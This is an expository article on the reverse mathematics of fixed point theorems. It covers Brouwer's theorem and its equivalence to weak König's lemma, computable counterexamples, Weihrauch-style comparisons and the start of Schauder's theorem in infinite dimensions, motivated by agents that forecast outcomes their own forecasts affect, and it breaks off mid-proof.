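# The axioms behind fixed point theorems in the theory of reflective agents

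## What does it mean to say which axioms a theorem needs?

Reverse mathematics is a branch of mathematical logic that determines which axioms a theorem needs. Mathematicians normally derive theorems from axioms, but in reverse mathematics they also start from a theorem and derive the axiom used to prove it. Harvey Friedman set out the subject in a talk at the International Congress of Mathematicians in 1974, and according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reverse Mathematics* (2024), logicians have since examined hundreds of theorems this way. Fixed point theorems are among them. A fixed point of a map f is a point x with f(x) = x, and a fixed point theorem gives conditions under which such a point exists.

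Theories of agents use these theorems because an agent that predicts a world containing itself has to solve an equation of this form. For example, a navigation program might forecast the chance x of a jam on a bridge and use the forecast to route its own users. If it announces 0, everyone drives onto the bridge and a jam is certain, but if it announces 1, many drivers stay away and the chance falls to one half. If the chance of a jam after a forecast of x is f(x) = 1 − x/2, then an accurate forecast is a solution of x = f(x), which is x = 2/3. This equation is easy to solve, but an agent that predicts thousands of quantities, each of which depends on all of its predictions, may have no formula to solve, so its designers rely on a theorem that a solution exists.

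Three such theorems matter most. By Brouwer's theorem, every continuous map from the n-dimensional cube [0,1]ⁿ to itself has a fixed point. Schauder's theorem extends this to every continuous map from a nonempty compact convex subset of a Banach space to itself. A Banach space is a complete normed vector space, possibly of infinite dimension. A set is convex if it contains the segment between any two of its points, and a subset of a Banach space is compact if it is closed and can be covered by finitely many balls of any given radius. Kakutani's theorem concerns a correspondence, which is a map F that assigns a set of points to each input. If F takes each point of a nonempty compact convex set in n-dimensional space to a nonempty convex subset of that set, and the graph of F is closed, then some x is a member of F(x).

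Logicians also use "fixed point" for a sentence that refers to its own provability, as in the proof of Löb's theorem, which concerns what a formal system can prove about its own proofs. This kind of fixed point is a string of symbols and does not involve continuity.

None of the three theorems, as stated, includes a method for computing the fixed point. This raises the question of how much one must assume about infinite sets to prove them.

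### The language and its three systems

To compare theorems from different fields, logicians write them all in one language, second-order arithmetic. It has two sorts of variables: small letters such as n and m stand for natural numbers, capitals such as X and Y for sets of natural numbers. Its other symbols are 0, 1, +, ·, =, < and ∈ (membership), with the usual logical vocabulary, including ∀ for "for all" and ∃ for "there exists". Simpson (2006), in *Subsystems of Second Order Arithmetic*, the field's main textbook, starts every system from the same eight basic axioms of arithmetic (n + 1 ≠ 0 is one) and then adds some form of induction and some axiom about which sets exist. Most of the set existence axioms are comprehension axioms, which have the shape

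∃X ∀n (n ∈ X ↔ φ(n)).

Under this axiom, there is a set X whose members are exactly the numbers with the property φ. The axiom's strength depends on which properties φ we allow.

A Σ⁰₁ formula has the form ∃m θ(m, n), and a Π⁰₁ formula has the form ∀m θ(m, n). Every quantifier inside θ ranges only over numbers below a stated limit, so a program can check θ in finitely many steps. "Program n halts" is Σ⁰₁ because it means that the program has stopped after some number m of steps, and its negation, "Program n runs for ever", is Π⁰₁.

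RCA0, the base system, has comprehension only for properties that one can put in both forms:

∀n (φ(n) ↔ ψ(n)) → ∃X ∀n (n ∈ X ↔ φ(n)), where φ is Σ⁰₁ and ψ is Π⁰₁.

In words: if one search would confirm every member and another search would confirm every non-member, then the set exists. Running both searches side by side settles each case, so the axiom provides the computable sets, and also whatever is computable from sets already given, because φ and ψ may mention other sets. The induction axiom of RCA0 is

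(φ(0) ∧ ∀n (φ(n) → φ(n + 1))) → ∀n φ(n), where φ is Σ⁰₁.

Induction is the principle that if a property holds of 0, and holds of n + 1 whenever it holds of n, then it holds of every natural number. RCA₀ includes this principle only for simple existential properties. RCA stands for "recursive comprehension axiom" ("recursive" is an older word for computable), and the 0 marks the limit on induction.

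WKL0 is RCA0 plus weak König's lemma (WKL), the statement that every infinite tree of finite 0-1 sequences has a path. Here a tree is a set T of finite sequences of 0s and 1s that contains every initial segment of each of its members, and a path through T is an infinite 0-1 sequence all of whose initial segments belong to T. The natural proof of WKL builds a path one step at a time. If T is infinite, then infinitely many of its sequences begin with 0 or infinitely many begin with 1, so we choose a side that has infinitely many and repeat. Each step requires knowing whether a given side has infinitely many sequences, and RCA0 does not in general provide a set that records the answers.

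ACA0 is RCA0 plus comprehension for every arithmetical formula, meaning every φ that quantifies over numbers only, however many alternations of ∀ and ∃ it contains. In ACA0 the set of all halting programs exists. So does the record of answers that the argument for König's lemma called for, and with it a particular path: at every fork, go left whenever the left side is infinite. For induction one axiom about sets is enough here,

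(0 ∈ X ∧ ∀n (n ∈ X → n + 1 ∈ X)) → ∀n (n ∈ X),

because comprehension turns every arithmetical property into a set to which one can apply it. ACA0 is strictly stronger than WKL0. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy traces the proof to a 1972 theorem of Jockusch and Soare, which yields a collection of sets that satisfies WKL0 but leaves out the set of halting programs.

Three theories older than these systems have variables only for numbers. Peano arithmetic (PA) has the basic axioms and induction for every formula in its language, and it proves the same statements about numbers as ACA0. Primitive recursive arithmetic (PRA) is much weaker. It has induction for formulas without quantifiers, and a symbol for each function that a program can compute using only loops whose number of rounds is fixed before they start. By known conservation theorems, PRA proves every statement provable in RCA0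 or WKL0 that has the form "for every m there is an n such that", followed by a condition that a program can check. Elementary function arithmetic (EFA) is weaker still. It has addition, multiplication and exponentiation, with induction only for formulas whose quantifiers are all bounded. Unlike RCA0, it cannot prove that a tower of n exponentials, 2 to the 2 to the 2 and so on, has a value for every n.

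### Real numbers, functions and closed sets as sets of numbers

The fixed point theorems are about real numbers and continuous maps, and second-order arithmetic has neither, so one has to code them. A formula such as (m + n)² + m codes a pair of natural numbers as a single number, from which one can recover m and n. One then codes integers as pairs of natural numbers, rationals as pairs of integers, and a sequence of rationals as a set of natural numbers.

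A real number is a sequence of rationals q₀, q₁, q₂, … that converges at a fixed speed:

|qₙ − qₙ₊ᵢ| ≤ 2⁻ⁿ for all n and i.

The decimal expansion of √2, cut off after n places, is an example: 1, 1.4, 1.41, 1.414 and so on. If a sequence could converge arbitrarily slowly, its first million terms would carry no information about its limit, but here qₙ is always within 2⁻ⁿ of the number. To confirm that one real p is smaller than another real q, a program searches for an n with qₙ − pₙ > 2⁻ⁿ⁺¹, so "p < q" is a Σ⁰₁ statement. Equality is Π⁰₁, because a finite stage can refute it but not confirm it. Simpson prefers a fixed speed of convergence because with ordinary convergent sequences both comparisons would need more quantifiers than RCA0 handles well. The other textbook definition identifies a real with the set of rationals below it. That works for single numbers, but Tanaka (2025), in *Topics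 in Applied Math*, points out that RCA0 cannot prove that two sequences of such reals have a term-by-term sum.

A continuous function f is coded as a list of pairs of balls. A pair (B, C) on the list means that f sends every point of B into the closed ball C. For the bridge forecast f(x) = 1 − x/2, one pair consists of the ball of radius 1/10 around 1/2 and the ball of radius 1/20 around 3/4. Shioji and Tanaka (1988), in *Fixed Point Theory in Weak Second-Order Arithmetic*, impose three conditions on the list. Two output balls paired with the same input ball must overlap. If (B, C) is on the list, then so is (B, C′) for every larger ball C′ containing C, and so is (B′, C) for every smaller ball B′ inside B. The function has a value at x if, for every tolerance ε > 0, the list contains a pair whose input ball contains x and whose output ball has radius below ε. To compute f(x) to within ε,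 one searches the list for such a pair.

An open set is also coded by a list of balls, whose union is the set. A closed set is the complement of an open set, so its code lists the balls that it avoids. A search through this list will eventually find a ball containing x if x lies outside the set, but will never end if x lies inside. Nothing in the code identifies a member, which is what Shioji and Tanaka mean when they remark that a closed set has only negative information about its members. When a program can list the excluded balls, the set is effectively closed. The fixed points of a computable map f form an effectively closed set, because wherever f moves a point, some pair of balls on the list for f is small enough to show it, but no finite number of pairs shows that f leaves a point exactly where it is. Shioji and Tanaka's own theorems often also require a closed set to have a sequence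 of its points that comes arbitrarily close to every other point in it. In the cube [0,1]ⁿ, the points with rational coordinates form such a sequence.

### Reversals

To show that a theorem needs an axiom, one proves the axiom from the theorem, which is called a reversal. In the classic example, the parallel postulate and the Pythagorean theorem each imply the other, given Euclid's other postulates. No weaker assumption could therefore replace the parallel postulate in proving the theorem. The background assumptions must be too weak to prove the theorem on their own, because any two statements that a system proves are trivially equivalent in it. In reverse mathematics, the background assumptions are usually those of RCA0.

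The Bolzano-Weierstrass theorem, by which every bounded sequence of real numbers has a convergent subsequence, is equivalent to ACA0. The textbook proof, which repeatedly halves an interval and keeps a half containing infinitely many terms, works in ACA0 because "infinitely many" here quantifies only over numbers. For the reversal, Simpson works in RCA0, assumes the theorem, and takes any Σ⁰₁ property, such as "program n halts". Let cₖ be the sum of 2⁻ⁿ over all n < k for which program n halts in fewer than k steps. The sequence of these sums is computable, never decreases, and never exceeds 2. By the theorem some subsequence converges, and since the terms never decrease, the whole sequence converges to the same limit c. Given c, we can decide whether program n halts by finding a k for which c − cₖ < 2⁻ⁿ. If program n has not halted in fewer than k steps, it never will, because halting later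 would add 2⁻ⁿ to the sum and carry it past c. The set of halting programs is therefore computable from c, so RCA0 proves that it exists. The same argument works for every Σ⁰₁ property, and repeating it adds one quantifier at a time until it covers all arithmetical formulas.

The Heine-Borel theorem is also about compactness, but it needs weaker axioms. It states that whenever a sequence of open intervals covers [0,1], finitely many of them cover it. Over RCA0 it is equivalent to weak König's lemma, and Tanaka gives a proof of both directions.

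To prove the theorem from weak König's lemma, we match each 0-1 sequence of length n with one of the 2ⁿ equal pieces of [0,1], so that adding a 0 or a 1 picks out the left or right half of the piece. A sequence of length n belongs to the tree T exactly when no interval numbered up to n in the cover contains its piece. If T had a path, the pieces along it would close in on a single real number x. Some interval of the cover contains x, and far enough along the path the pieces would fit inside that interval, so their sequences would not be in T. This is a contradiction, so T has no path, and by weak König's lemma T is finite. Some length n therefore has no sequences in T, so each of the 2ⁿ pieces lies inside an interval numbered up to n, and these intervals cover [0,1].

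The reversal must show that a tree T without a path is finite. This time the sequences correspond to the pieces of Cantor's middle-third set, the set that remains when one removes the open middle third of [0,1], then the middle third of each remaining part, and so on. Neighbouring pieces now have gaps between them. The cover consists of all the removed middle thirds and, for each shortest sequence not in T, its piece widened slightly at both ends. These intervals cover [0,1], since a point they missed would give a path through T. By Heine-Borel, finitely many of them suffice. But no widened piece can be dropped, because each contains points that are in no other interval of the cover. So there are only finitely many shortest sequences outside T, and T is finite.

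The two theorems are easy to confuse because both express the idea that [0,1] is compact. Bolzano-Weierstrass gives a limit, and for a suitable sequence one can compute the set of halting programs from that limit. Heine-Borel gives only a finite list of intervals, which a program could find by trying longer and longer initial parts of the cover, so the theorem is needed only to show that the search ends.

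### A computable tree with no computable path

These equivalences are informative because RCA0 does not prove weak König's lemma by itself. The proof of this uses a tree that the logician Stephen Kleene described in 1952, which is infinite and computable but has no path that a program can compute.

In one version, close to Simpson's, all programs are numbered, and a 0-1 sequence of length k belongs to the tree if its entries satisfy the following rule for every n < k. If program n halts on input n within k steps with output 0, entry n must be 1, and if it halts within k steps with output 1, entry n must be 0. Otherwise entry n can be either 0 or 1.

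Shortening a sequence only removes requirements, so the sequences form a tree. The tree is computable because the test takes finitely many steps, and it is infinite because for each k we can run the programs and choose entries that meet the requirements. A path h must meet every requirement, so whenever program n outputs 0 or 1 on input n, h(n) is the other digit. No program computes a path. If program e computed h, then on input e it would output h(e), which is 0 or 1, and h(e) would have to differ from itself.

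The tree still has paths. One is the sequence h, where h(n) = 1 if program n outputs 0 on input n, and h(n) = 0 otherwise. But no program can keep to the branches that continue forever. A sequence can pass the test at length k and still have no infinite extension that passes, because some program n below k may halt only after a billion steps and output the same digit that the sequence has at position n.

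Every axiom of RCA0 is true in a mathematical universe that has the ordinary natural numbers and only the computable sets. This universe contains Kleene's tree, which is infinite, but none of the tree's paths, so weak König's lemma is false there. Anything RCA0 proves is true wherever its axioms are true, so RCA0 does not prove the lemma. Heine-Borel also fails in this universe, because Simpson constructs a computable sequence of rational intervals that covers every computable real in [0,1], although no finite part of the sequence covers the whole interval.

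RCA0 is enough even to prove that the bridge forecast has a fixed point, because the problem is one-dimensional. Tanaka proves the one-dimensional case by applying the intermediate value theorem to x − f(x). If some rational q satisfies f(q) = q, then q is a fixed point. Otherwise, a finite computation determines whether f(q) is above or below q for each rational q, and repeatedly halving the interval closes in on a fixed point. This argument fails for two forecasts that depend on each other, because f can move a point of the square in any direction, so there is no "above" or "below" to determine which half to keep. Shioji and Tanaka prove that Brouwer's theorem for the square [0,1]² is already equivalent to weak König's lemma.

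## Why does Brouwer's theorem need weak König's lemma?

The usual proofs of Brouwer's theorem have two parts. The first finds points that the map hardly moves, and its core is finite combinatorics. The second requires weak König's lemma to derive from these a point that the map does not move at all. The reversal shows that no weaker axiom is enough. This section uses a triangle instead of a square where that is simpler. This does not affect the result, because a continuous change of coordinates turns a triangle into a square.

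### Points that the map hardly moves

Sperner's lemma concerns a triangle cut into small triangles that meet edge to edge, with every vertex labelled 1, 2 or 3. The three corners of the large triangle must have different labels, and a vertex on one of its sides must have the same label as one of that side's two corners. By the lemma, some small triangle then has all three labels.

The proof counts doors, which are edges whose ends have the labels 1 and 2. A small triangle has exactly one door if it has all three labels, and none or two otherwise. Adding up the doors of all the small triangles counts each interior door twice and each door on the outer boundary once. The outer doors all lie on the side between corners 1 and 2, and their number is odd because the labels along that side start at 1 and end at 2. The total is therefore odd, so an odd number of small triangles have all three labels.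 A similar count, by induction, works in every dimension.

*Constructive equivalence between Brouwer's fixed-point theorem and weak König's lemma* (Kawai, 2026) gives a full proof that Sperner's lemma yields approximate fixed points. In two dimensions, the proof gives each point x of a triangle three coordinates that are at least 0 and add up to 1, where coordinate i is 1 at corner i and 0 on the opposite side. Let f be a continuous map from the triangle to itself, and let the distance f moves x be the largest change in any coordinate. Fix a small δ > 0 and a fine subdivision of the triangle. A program cannot always decide whether f moves a vertex by more than 2δ, but it can always confirm at least one of two claims: that f moves the vertex by more than 2δ, or that f moves it by less than 4δ. If it confirms "less than 4δ" for some vertex, that vertex is an approximate fixed point.

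Suppose instead that f moves every vertex by more than 2δ. The coordinates of x and of f(x) both add up to 1, so the three changes add up to 0, and some coordinate must fall by more than δ. Label the vertex with the number of such a coordinate. A coordinate that is already 0 cannot fall, so the labels satisfy the conditions of Sperner's lemma, and some small triangle has all three labels. At its vertex with label 1, coordinate 1 falls, so some other coordinate rises, say coordinate 2. At the vertex with label 2, coordinate 2 falls by more than δ, so the change in coordinate 2 differs by more than δ between two neighbouring vertices. This is impossible if the triangles are small enough that x and f(x) each vary by less than δ/2 across any of them.

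Choosing a subdivision that fine requires a single bound for the whole triangle. A modulus of uniform continuity, which is a function h such that any two points closer than 2⁻ʰ⁽ᵉ⁾ have images closer than 2⁻ᵉ, supplies this bound. For maps that come with a modulus, RCA0 proves that approximate fixed points exist for every tolerance. But a map coded as a list of pairs of balls does not come with a modulus, and RCA0 cannot prove that every such map has one.

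Shioji and Tanaka show that weak König's lemma closes this gap through the Heine-Borel theorem. Given a tolerance ε, take all the input balls whose output balls have radius below ε/2. They cover the square, so finitely many of them do. For each ball in this finite cover and each l, take the ball with the same center and a radius smaller by 2⁻ˡ. These smaller balls still cover the square, so again finitely many suffice. Let L be the largest l among them. Any two points less than 2⁻ᴸ apart lie in a common ball from the first finite cover, so their images are less than ε apart. A program can find both finite covers by search, and this yields the modulus h. For the combinatorial part, Shioji and Tanaka use David Gale's proof, which replaces Sperner's lemma with the fact that a completely filled Hex board always has a winner.

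### From approximate to exact

Let g(x) be the distance between x and f(x). So far we know that g takes values arbitrarily close to 0, and we want a point where g is 0. Kawai gets such a point from the minimum principle, which states that every uniformly continuous real-valued function on a compact space attains its minimum. *The strength of the minimum principle in constructive reverse mathematics* (Kawai 2026), a companion paper, proves that this principle is equivalent to weak König's lemma.

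To apply the argument to g, we cut the triangle in half from the midpoint of its longest side to the opposite corner, then keep cutting each piece the same way. Each 0-1 sequence of length k then names one of 2ᵏ pieces. For each piece, a program can approximate the greatest lower bound of g on it closely enough to confirm at least one of "below 2⁻ᵏ" and "above 2⁻ᵏ⁻¹", and return one that it has confirmed. We put the sequence into T if the program returns "below 2⁻ᵏ".

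The set T is a tree. If a sequence of length k + 1 belongs to T, the bound on its piece is below 2⁻ᵏ⁻¹, and the bound on the larger piece that contains it is no higher, so the program cannot have chosen "above 2⁻ᵏ⁻¹" for the larger piece. T is also infinite, because there are only finitely many pieces at each length, and g comes arbitrarily close to 0 on at least one of them. By weak König's lemma, T has a path. The pieces along the path shrink to a point x, and g(x) = 0 because g is continuous. Given f and its modulus, a program can compute everything in this argument except the path.

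For the converse, let T be an infinite tree, and for each infinite 0-1 sequence α let f(α) be the sum of 2⁻ⁱ over all i for which the first i entries of α do not form a member of T. Then f comes arbitrarily close to 0, since T contains arbitrarily long sequences, and f(α) = 0 only if α is a path through T. So any principle guaranteeing that such functions attain 0 whenever they come arbitrarily close to it implies that every infinite tree has a path.

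Brouwer proposed the approximate theorem as a substitute for the exact one when he turned against non-constructive proofs. According to Kihara's *The Brouwer invariance theorems in reverse mathematics* (2020), he also saw its limitation. No algorithm can take a sequence of points x₀, x₁, x₂, …, where f moves xₙ by less than 2⁻ⁿ, and always produce approximations to an actual fixed point, because the sequence may switch between distant regions where f moves every point only slightly.

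Over RCA0, Sperner's lemma and Brouwer's theorem are not equivalent from dimension two on, since RCA0 proves Sperner's lemma but not Brouwer's theorem for the square. They are often called equivalent, and each does have a proof that uses the other, but the proofs of Brouwer's theorem also rely on compactness or completeness, as Minagawa (2025) points out in *On the (In)equivalence of Brouwer's Fixed Point Theorem and Sperner's Lemma*. In dimension one RCA0 proves both, so Minagawa separates them by replacing the real numbers with the rationals. Sperner's lemma for a line states that if the first point in a row has the label 0 and the last has the label 1, then two neighbours have different labels, which is true of rational points as well as real ones. Brouwer's theorem fails for the rationals, because the map that sends every rational in [1, 2] below √2 to 2, and every one above √2 to 1,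 is continuous on the rationals and has no fixed point.

### The reversal

To derive weak König's lemma from Brouwer's theorem, Shioji and Tanaka work in RCA0 and suppose that the lemma fails. They then use V. P. Orevkov's 1963 construction to build a continuous map of the square that moves every point.

If weak König's lemma fails, so does the Heine-Borel theorem, and there is a sequence of open intervals with rational endpoints that cover [0,1] although no finite number of them do. By adding these intervals one at a time and keeping only the part not already covered, we get closed intervals J₀, J₁, J₂, … that overlap at most in endpoints and still cover [0,1], but again no finite number of them do. We can choose them so that J₀ begins at 0 and J₁ ends at 1. The rectangles Jᵢ × Jₖ then cover the square [0,1]².

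The aim is to construct a retraction of the square onto its boundary, which is a continuous map f that sends every point of the square to the boundary and fixes every boundary point. Stage k adds the rectangles whose sides are Jₖ and some Jᵢ with i ≤ k. These rectangles form one or more connected pieces, each with a free side that touches neither the earlier rectangles nor the boundary of the square. The free side exists because a run of touching intervals from J₀, …, Jₖ cannot fill [0,1], so at least one end of the run borders on a gap.

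Suppose a piece is a single rectangle. f may already have values on some of its sides, from earlier stages or from the boundary. We choose values on the remaining sides, except the free one, so that they join up continuously along the boundary of the square. Then we project the rectangle from a point just beyond the free side onto the other three sides, and give each point the value of f at its projection. Pieces of other shapes work similarly. If finitely many intervals covered [0,1], the last rectangle would have neighbours or boundary on all four sides, so it would have no free side to project from.

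Because the original intervals were open, every point of the square eventually lies in the interior of a finite block of rectangles where f already has its final values, so we can list pairs of balls that code f.

Let r be the quarter turn of the square about its centre, and suppose r(f(x)) = x for some x. Then x lies on the boundary, so f(x) = x, and hence r(x) = x. But a quarter turn moves every point of the boundary, so the map that takes x to r(f(x)) has no fixed point. This contradicts Brouwer's theorem, so weak König's lemma must hold.

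If weak König's lemma failed, other familiar facts of geometry would fail too. Kihara shows how to use any failure of the lemma to construct a copy of four-dimensional space inside three-dimensional space.

### Computable maps without computable fixed points

In the universe that contains only the computable sets, weak König's lemma fails, so the construction yields an actual map. Orevkov's result was of this kind. *Computable counter-examples to the Brouwer fixed-point theorem* (Potgieter, 2008) describes it as a program that turns a description of any computable point of the square into a description of a different point. The map has no continuous extension to the whole square. Because the computable points are dense, an extension of Orevkov's retraction would retract the real square onto its boundary, which Brouwer's theorem rules out.

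Orevkov's map is undefined at most points, so one might object that it is not a counterexample to anything in ordinary mathematics. In 1985, G. Baigger answered this objection with a computable map that is defined and continuous on the whole square and has no computable fixed point. The construction uses intervals J₀, J₁, J₂, … that cover every computable real in [0,1] but not every real. One can obtain such intervals from Kleene's tree.

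Let the block Cₙ be the union of all rectangles Jₖ × Jₗ with k and l at most n. At stage n, Baigger's map fixes the points outside Cₙ and in a thin margin along its edge, and moves all the others. Points near the margin move towards a target, the first point where the diagonal leaves the block, and the distance they move shrinks to zero at the margin. When the block grows, the target jumps, and the map must gradually turn its direction of movement from the old target to the new one. The margin becomes thinner at each stage. In the limit, the map moves exactly the points that lie in some block.

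A point (x, y) is in no block if x or y lies outside all the intervals Jₙ. The fixed points therefore fill vertical and horizontal lines across the square, and each fixed point has at least one coordinate that no program can compute. If the chances of a jam on two bridges responded to a pair of forecasts in this way, accurate forecasts would exist, but no program could compute both numbers of an accurate pair.

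Baigger's map shows that RCA0 does not prove Brouwer's theorem for the square. The equivalence with weak König's lemma is stronger, since it identifies exactly which axiom RCA0 needs to prove the theorem. But Shioji and Tanaka's proof of the reversal starts by assuming that the lemma fails, so it gives no direct way to turn a fixed point into a path through a particular tree. Kawai's proof in the paper on Brouwer's theorem is designed to provide one. It uses EL0, a system that becomes RCA0 when one adds the law of excluded middle, the principle that every statement is either true or false.

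Given an infinite tree T, Kawai reads each 0-1 sequence as the binary expansion of a number in [0,1], then builds a map of the square that moves (x, y) whenever the expansions of x and y both leave T. By Brouwer's theorem the map has a fixed point, and the expansions of its two coordinates cannot both leave T. To pick out one that stays in T, Kawai uses the lesser limited principle of omniscience (LLPO): if at most one of two searches can succeed, then the first never succeeds or the second never does. This is obvious with excluded middle but a real assumption without it. Brouwer's theorem for the interval implies both LLPO and the existence of binary expansions, so Brouwer's theorem and weak König's lemma are equivalent even over EL0.

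Kawai's printed formula for the map, a limit of averages, needs correcting. If T has only one path, the regions where both expansions leave T are dense in the square. The formula sends all of these regions to the boundary before a final quarter turn, so if it gave a continuous map, the map before that turn would be a retraction of the square onto its boundary, which is impossible. One can avoid this by leaving gaps between the intervals, as in Cantor's middle-third set, and letting the displacement shrink to zero at the edges of the regions, as Baigger did.

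### Why one dimension is different

RCA0 proves Brouwer's theorem for [0,1] by repeated halving, so no construction like Baigger's can work there. Potgieter explains that on a line, a small movement to the left can change into a small movement to the right only by passing through zero, which creates a fixed point at an unwanted place. In the plane, the change can go through upward or downward movements instead.

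Every computable map from [0,1] to itself has a computable fixed point. This does not mean that one program can find a fixed point for every such map, as the following example shows. Let f(x) = x + d(x), where d falls linearly from 1/6 at x = 0 to a small number e at x = 1/3, stays at e until x = 2/3, and falls linearly to −1/6 at x = 1. The fixed points of f are the points where d is zero.

| Height e of the plateau | Fixed points of f |
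|---|---|
| 0.001 | one, near 0.669 |
| 0 | every point from 1/3 to 2/3 |
| −0.001 | one, near 0.331 |

For each computable e, there is a program that computes a fixed point. If e is positive or negative, the program solves a linear equation, and if e is 0, it prints 1/2. But these are different programs, and choosing between them requires knowing the sign of e.

Suppose a single program could take any such f, given as better and better approximations, and return a rational number within 0.1 of a fixed point. On the map with e = 0, it returns some number p after finitely many steps, having read f only to finite precision. For a tiny enough positive e, and for a tiny enough negative one, the program could have read the same approximations, so it would again return p. One of these two maps has its only fixed point above 2/3, and the other has its only fixed point below 1/3. No number is within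 0.1 of both fixed points, so the program fails on at least one of the maps.

The proof in RCA0 avoids this difficulty by using excluded middle. It begins with two cases, one where f fixes some rational number and one where it fixes none, and no program can decide in general which case holds. The example also illustrates Kihara's remark about approximations. When e = 0.001, f moves every point of the plateau by only 0.001, so 0.4 is a good approximate fixed point although the nearest exact one is more than a quarter of the interval away.

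### Comparing problems by uniform algorithms

Reverse mathematics therefore doesn't distinguish uniform from non-uniform computability, which matters to anyone who wants to compute fixed points. *Effective Choice and Boundedness Principles in Computable Analysis* (Brattka and Gherardi, 2009) studies this distinction by treating a theorem of the form "for every x there is a y such that …" as a problem, in which x is the input and any suitable y is a correct output. The problem is uniformly computable if one program solves it for all inputs, and non-uniformly computable if every computable input has some computable output. Brouwer's theorem for the interval is non-uniformly computable but not uniformly computable, and Brouwer's theorem for the square is neither.

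Weihrauch reducibility, which Klaus Weihrauch introduced in the 1990s, is a way to compare problems that no program solves. A problem F is reducible to a problem G, written F ≤ G, if there are two programs K and H such that K turns any input x of F into an input K(x) of G, and H computes a correct output for x from x and any correct output for K(x). With these programs, a single use of a device that solves G would be enough to solve F. Two problems are equivalent if each is reducible to the other.

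The argument from the minimum principle shows that Brouwer's theorem is reducible to weak König's lemma in every dimension. K computes a modulus for f and then the tree T, and H converts a path through T into a point. The search for a modulus always ends here because the real square is compact, whether or not RCA0 can prove that it is.

Reducing weak König's lemma to Brouwer's theorem is harder than their equivalence over RCA0 might suggest. Let A be a nonempty closed subset of [0,1], coded by a list of the intervals it avoids. Finding a point of A is equivalent to weak König's lemma. Baigger's construction turns A into a map of the square whose fixed points are the pairs (x, y) with x in A or y in A. But given such a pair, no program can in general pick a coordinate that lies in A. Brattka, Le Roux and colleagues (2012) prove in *Connected Choice and the Brouwer Fixed Point Theorem* that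 a device that returned only such pairs would be almost useless for other problems. It could not even solve LLPO, the problem of naming, from two searches, one that never succeeds.

They therefore use a different approach, based on a problem they call connected choice. The input is a nonempty connected closed subset of the cube [0,1]ⁿ, coded in the same way, and the output is any point of the set. For every n, connected choice is equivalent to finding fixed points in dimension n.

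The reduction of fixed points to connected choice starts by enclosing the set of fixed points of f in finitely many separate regions. Each region has an index, an integer that a program can compute from the values of f on the region's edge, where f has no fixed points. A region whose index is not 0 must contain a fixed point. The indices of the regions sum to the index of the whole cube, which is not 0, so at least one region has a nonzero index. The program picks such a region, divides it further and repeats. The chosen regions narrow to one connected component of the set of fixed points, and connected choice supplies a point of that component.

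For the other direction, they start from a connected set A and enclose it in a shrinking sequence of regions, with a path leading from each region into the next. They then define a map that pushes points along these paths towards A and leaves exactly the points of A fixed.

In dimension one, a connected closed set is a single point or an interval. Brattka and Gherardi describe the task as finding a number between a sequence of lower bounds and a sequence of upper bounds, which would be trivial if one could see both sequences in full. In the plateau example, the bounds can stay close to 1/3 and 2/3 for arbitrarily long before one of them moves across to the other. If the set is a single point, the bounds converge to it, so a program can compute it. If the set is an interval, it contains a rational number, which is also computable. So every computable input has a computable output in dimension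 one, which makes the problem strictly easier than weak König's lemma.

From dimension three on, connected choice is equivalent to weak König's lemma, and the proof needs only one more coordinate than Baigger's construction. Given a closed subset A of [0,1], form the set

(A × [0,1] × {0}) ∪ (A × A × [0,1]) ∪ ([0,1] × A × {1}).

This set is connected, because the vertical lines in the middle part join the bottom to the top. Let (x, y, z) be any point in the set. If z < 1, the point lies in one of the first two parts, so x is in A. If z > 0, it lies in one of the last two parts, so y is in A. A program can always confirm at least one of z < 1 and z > 0, so it can find a coordinate in A.

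The square has no third coordinate to encode this information, so Brattka and colleagues use a much more intricate set to prove that connected choice in dimension two is also equivalent to weak König's lemma. The set is the limit of ever longer and thinner strips folded inside one another. It is connected but in general not path-connected, meaning that some of its points cannot be joined by a path within it. They leave open whether the equivalence still holds for path-connected sets.

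The dimension also affects how many problems one can solve at once. A device that finds fixed points of maps of the square can handle two unrelated maps of the square in a single use, but a device for the interval cannot handle two maps of the interval this way.

Limiting how fast the map varies makes a fixed point easier to find only if the limit is strict enough. Suppose that |f(x) − f(y)| ≤ L·|x − y| for all x and y. If L < 1, there is exactly one fixed point, and a program can find it by applying f repeatedly. For the bridge forecast 1 − x/2, where L = 1/2, this gives 0, 1, 1/2, 3/4, 5/8 and so on, which converges to 2/3. If L is any fixed number above 1, Brattka and colleagues show that finding a fixed point is as hard as for continuous maps in general. If L = 1, the problem is not computable, but it is strictly easier than weak König's lemma in every dimension. In dimension one it is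 as hard as the general problem for continuous maps, and from dimension two on its difficulty lies between the other two cases. The plateau map has L = 1, since for small e its three segments have slopes 1/2 + 3e, 1 and 1/2 − 3e.

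## Do Schauder's, Kakutani's and other fixed point theorems need more?

Brouwer's theorem covers an agent that makes finitely many forecasts. An agent that makes infinitely many, such as one for every future day, needs a fixed point in a space of infinite sequences, which Schauder's theorem provides. That theorem needs no axiom stronger than weak König's lemma. For correspondences, whether a stronger axiom is needed depends on how one codes the sets F(x).

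### Infinitely many dimensions

Let Rᴺ be the space of all infinite sequences x = (x₀, x₁, x₂, …) of real numbers, and let [0,1]ᴺ be the subset where every xᵢ lies between 0 and 1. A basic ball in Rᴺ restricts only finitely many coordinates, so a map f is continuous if finitely many coordinates of x, known to some finite precision, determine any finitely many coordinates of f(x) to within a given tolerance. Rᴺ is not a Banach space, but it is locally convex, meaning that every point has arbitrarily small convex neighbourhoods, and Tychonoff extended Schauder's theorem to all locally convex spaces.

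Shioji and Tanaka prove the theorem for Rᴺ in WKL0. They show that every continuous map from C to C has a fixed point if C is a nonempty, compact, convex, closed subset of Rᴺ and some sequence of points of C comes arbitrarily close to every point of C. "Compact" here means that C has the Heine-Borel property, so if a sequence of balls covers C, finitely many of them cover it.

The proof assumes that f has no fixed point and uses compactness twice. First, every point of C lies in a ball whose image under f is a positive distance from the ball. Finitely many such balls cover C, so there are an n and an ε > 0 such that, for every x in C, x and f(x) differ by more than ε in at least one of the first n coordinates.

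Second, for each a in A, collect the balls that f maps to within ε of a in the first n coordinates. Since A comes close to every value f(x), all these balls together cover C, so finitely many do, and they belong to finitely many points a₀, …, aₖ. Let dᵢ(x) measure how deep x lies inside the balls belonging to aᵢ, with dᵢ(x) = 0 if x is outside all of them. At every x at least one of these numbers is positive, so we can use them as weights in an average:

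g(x) = (d₀(x)a₀ + … + dₖ(x)aₖ) / (d₀(x) + … + dₖ(x)).

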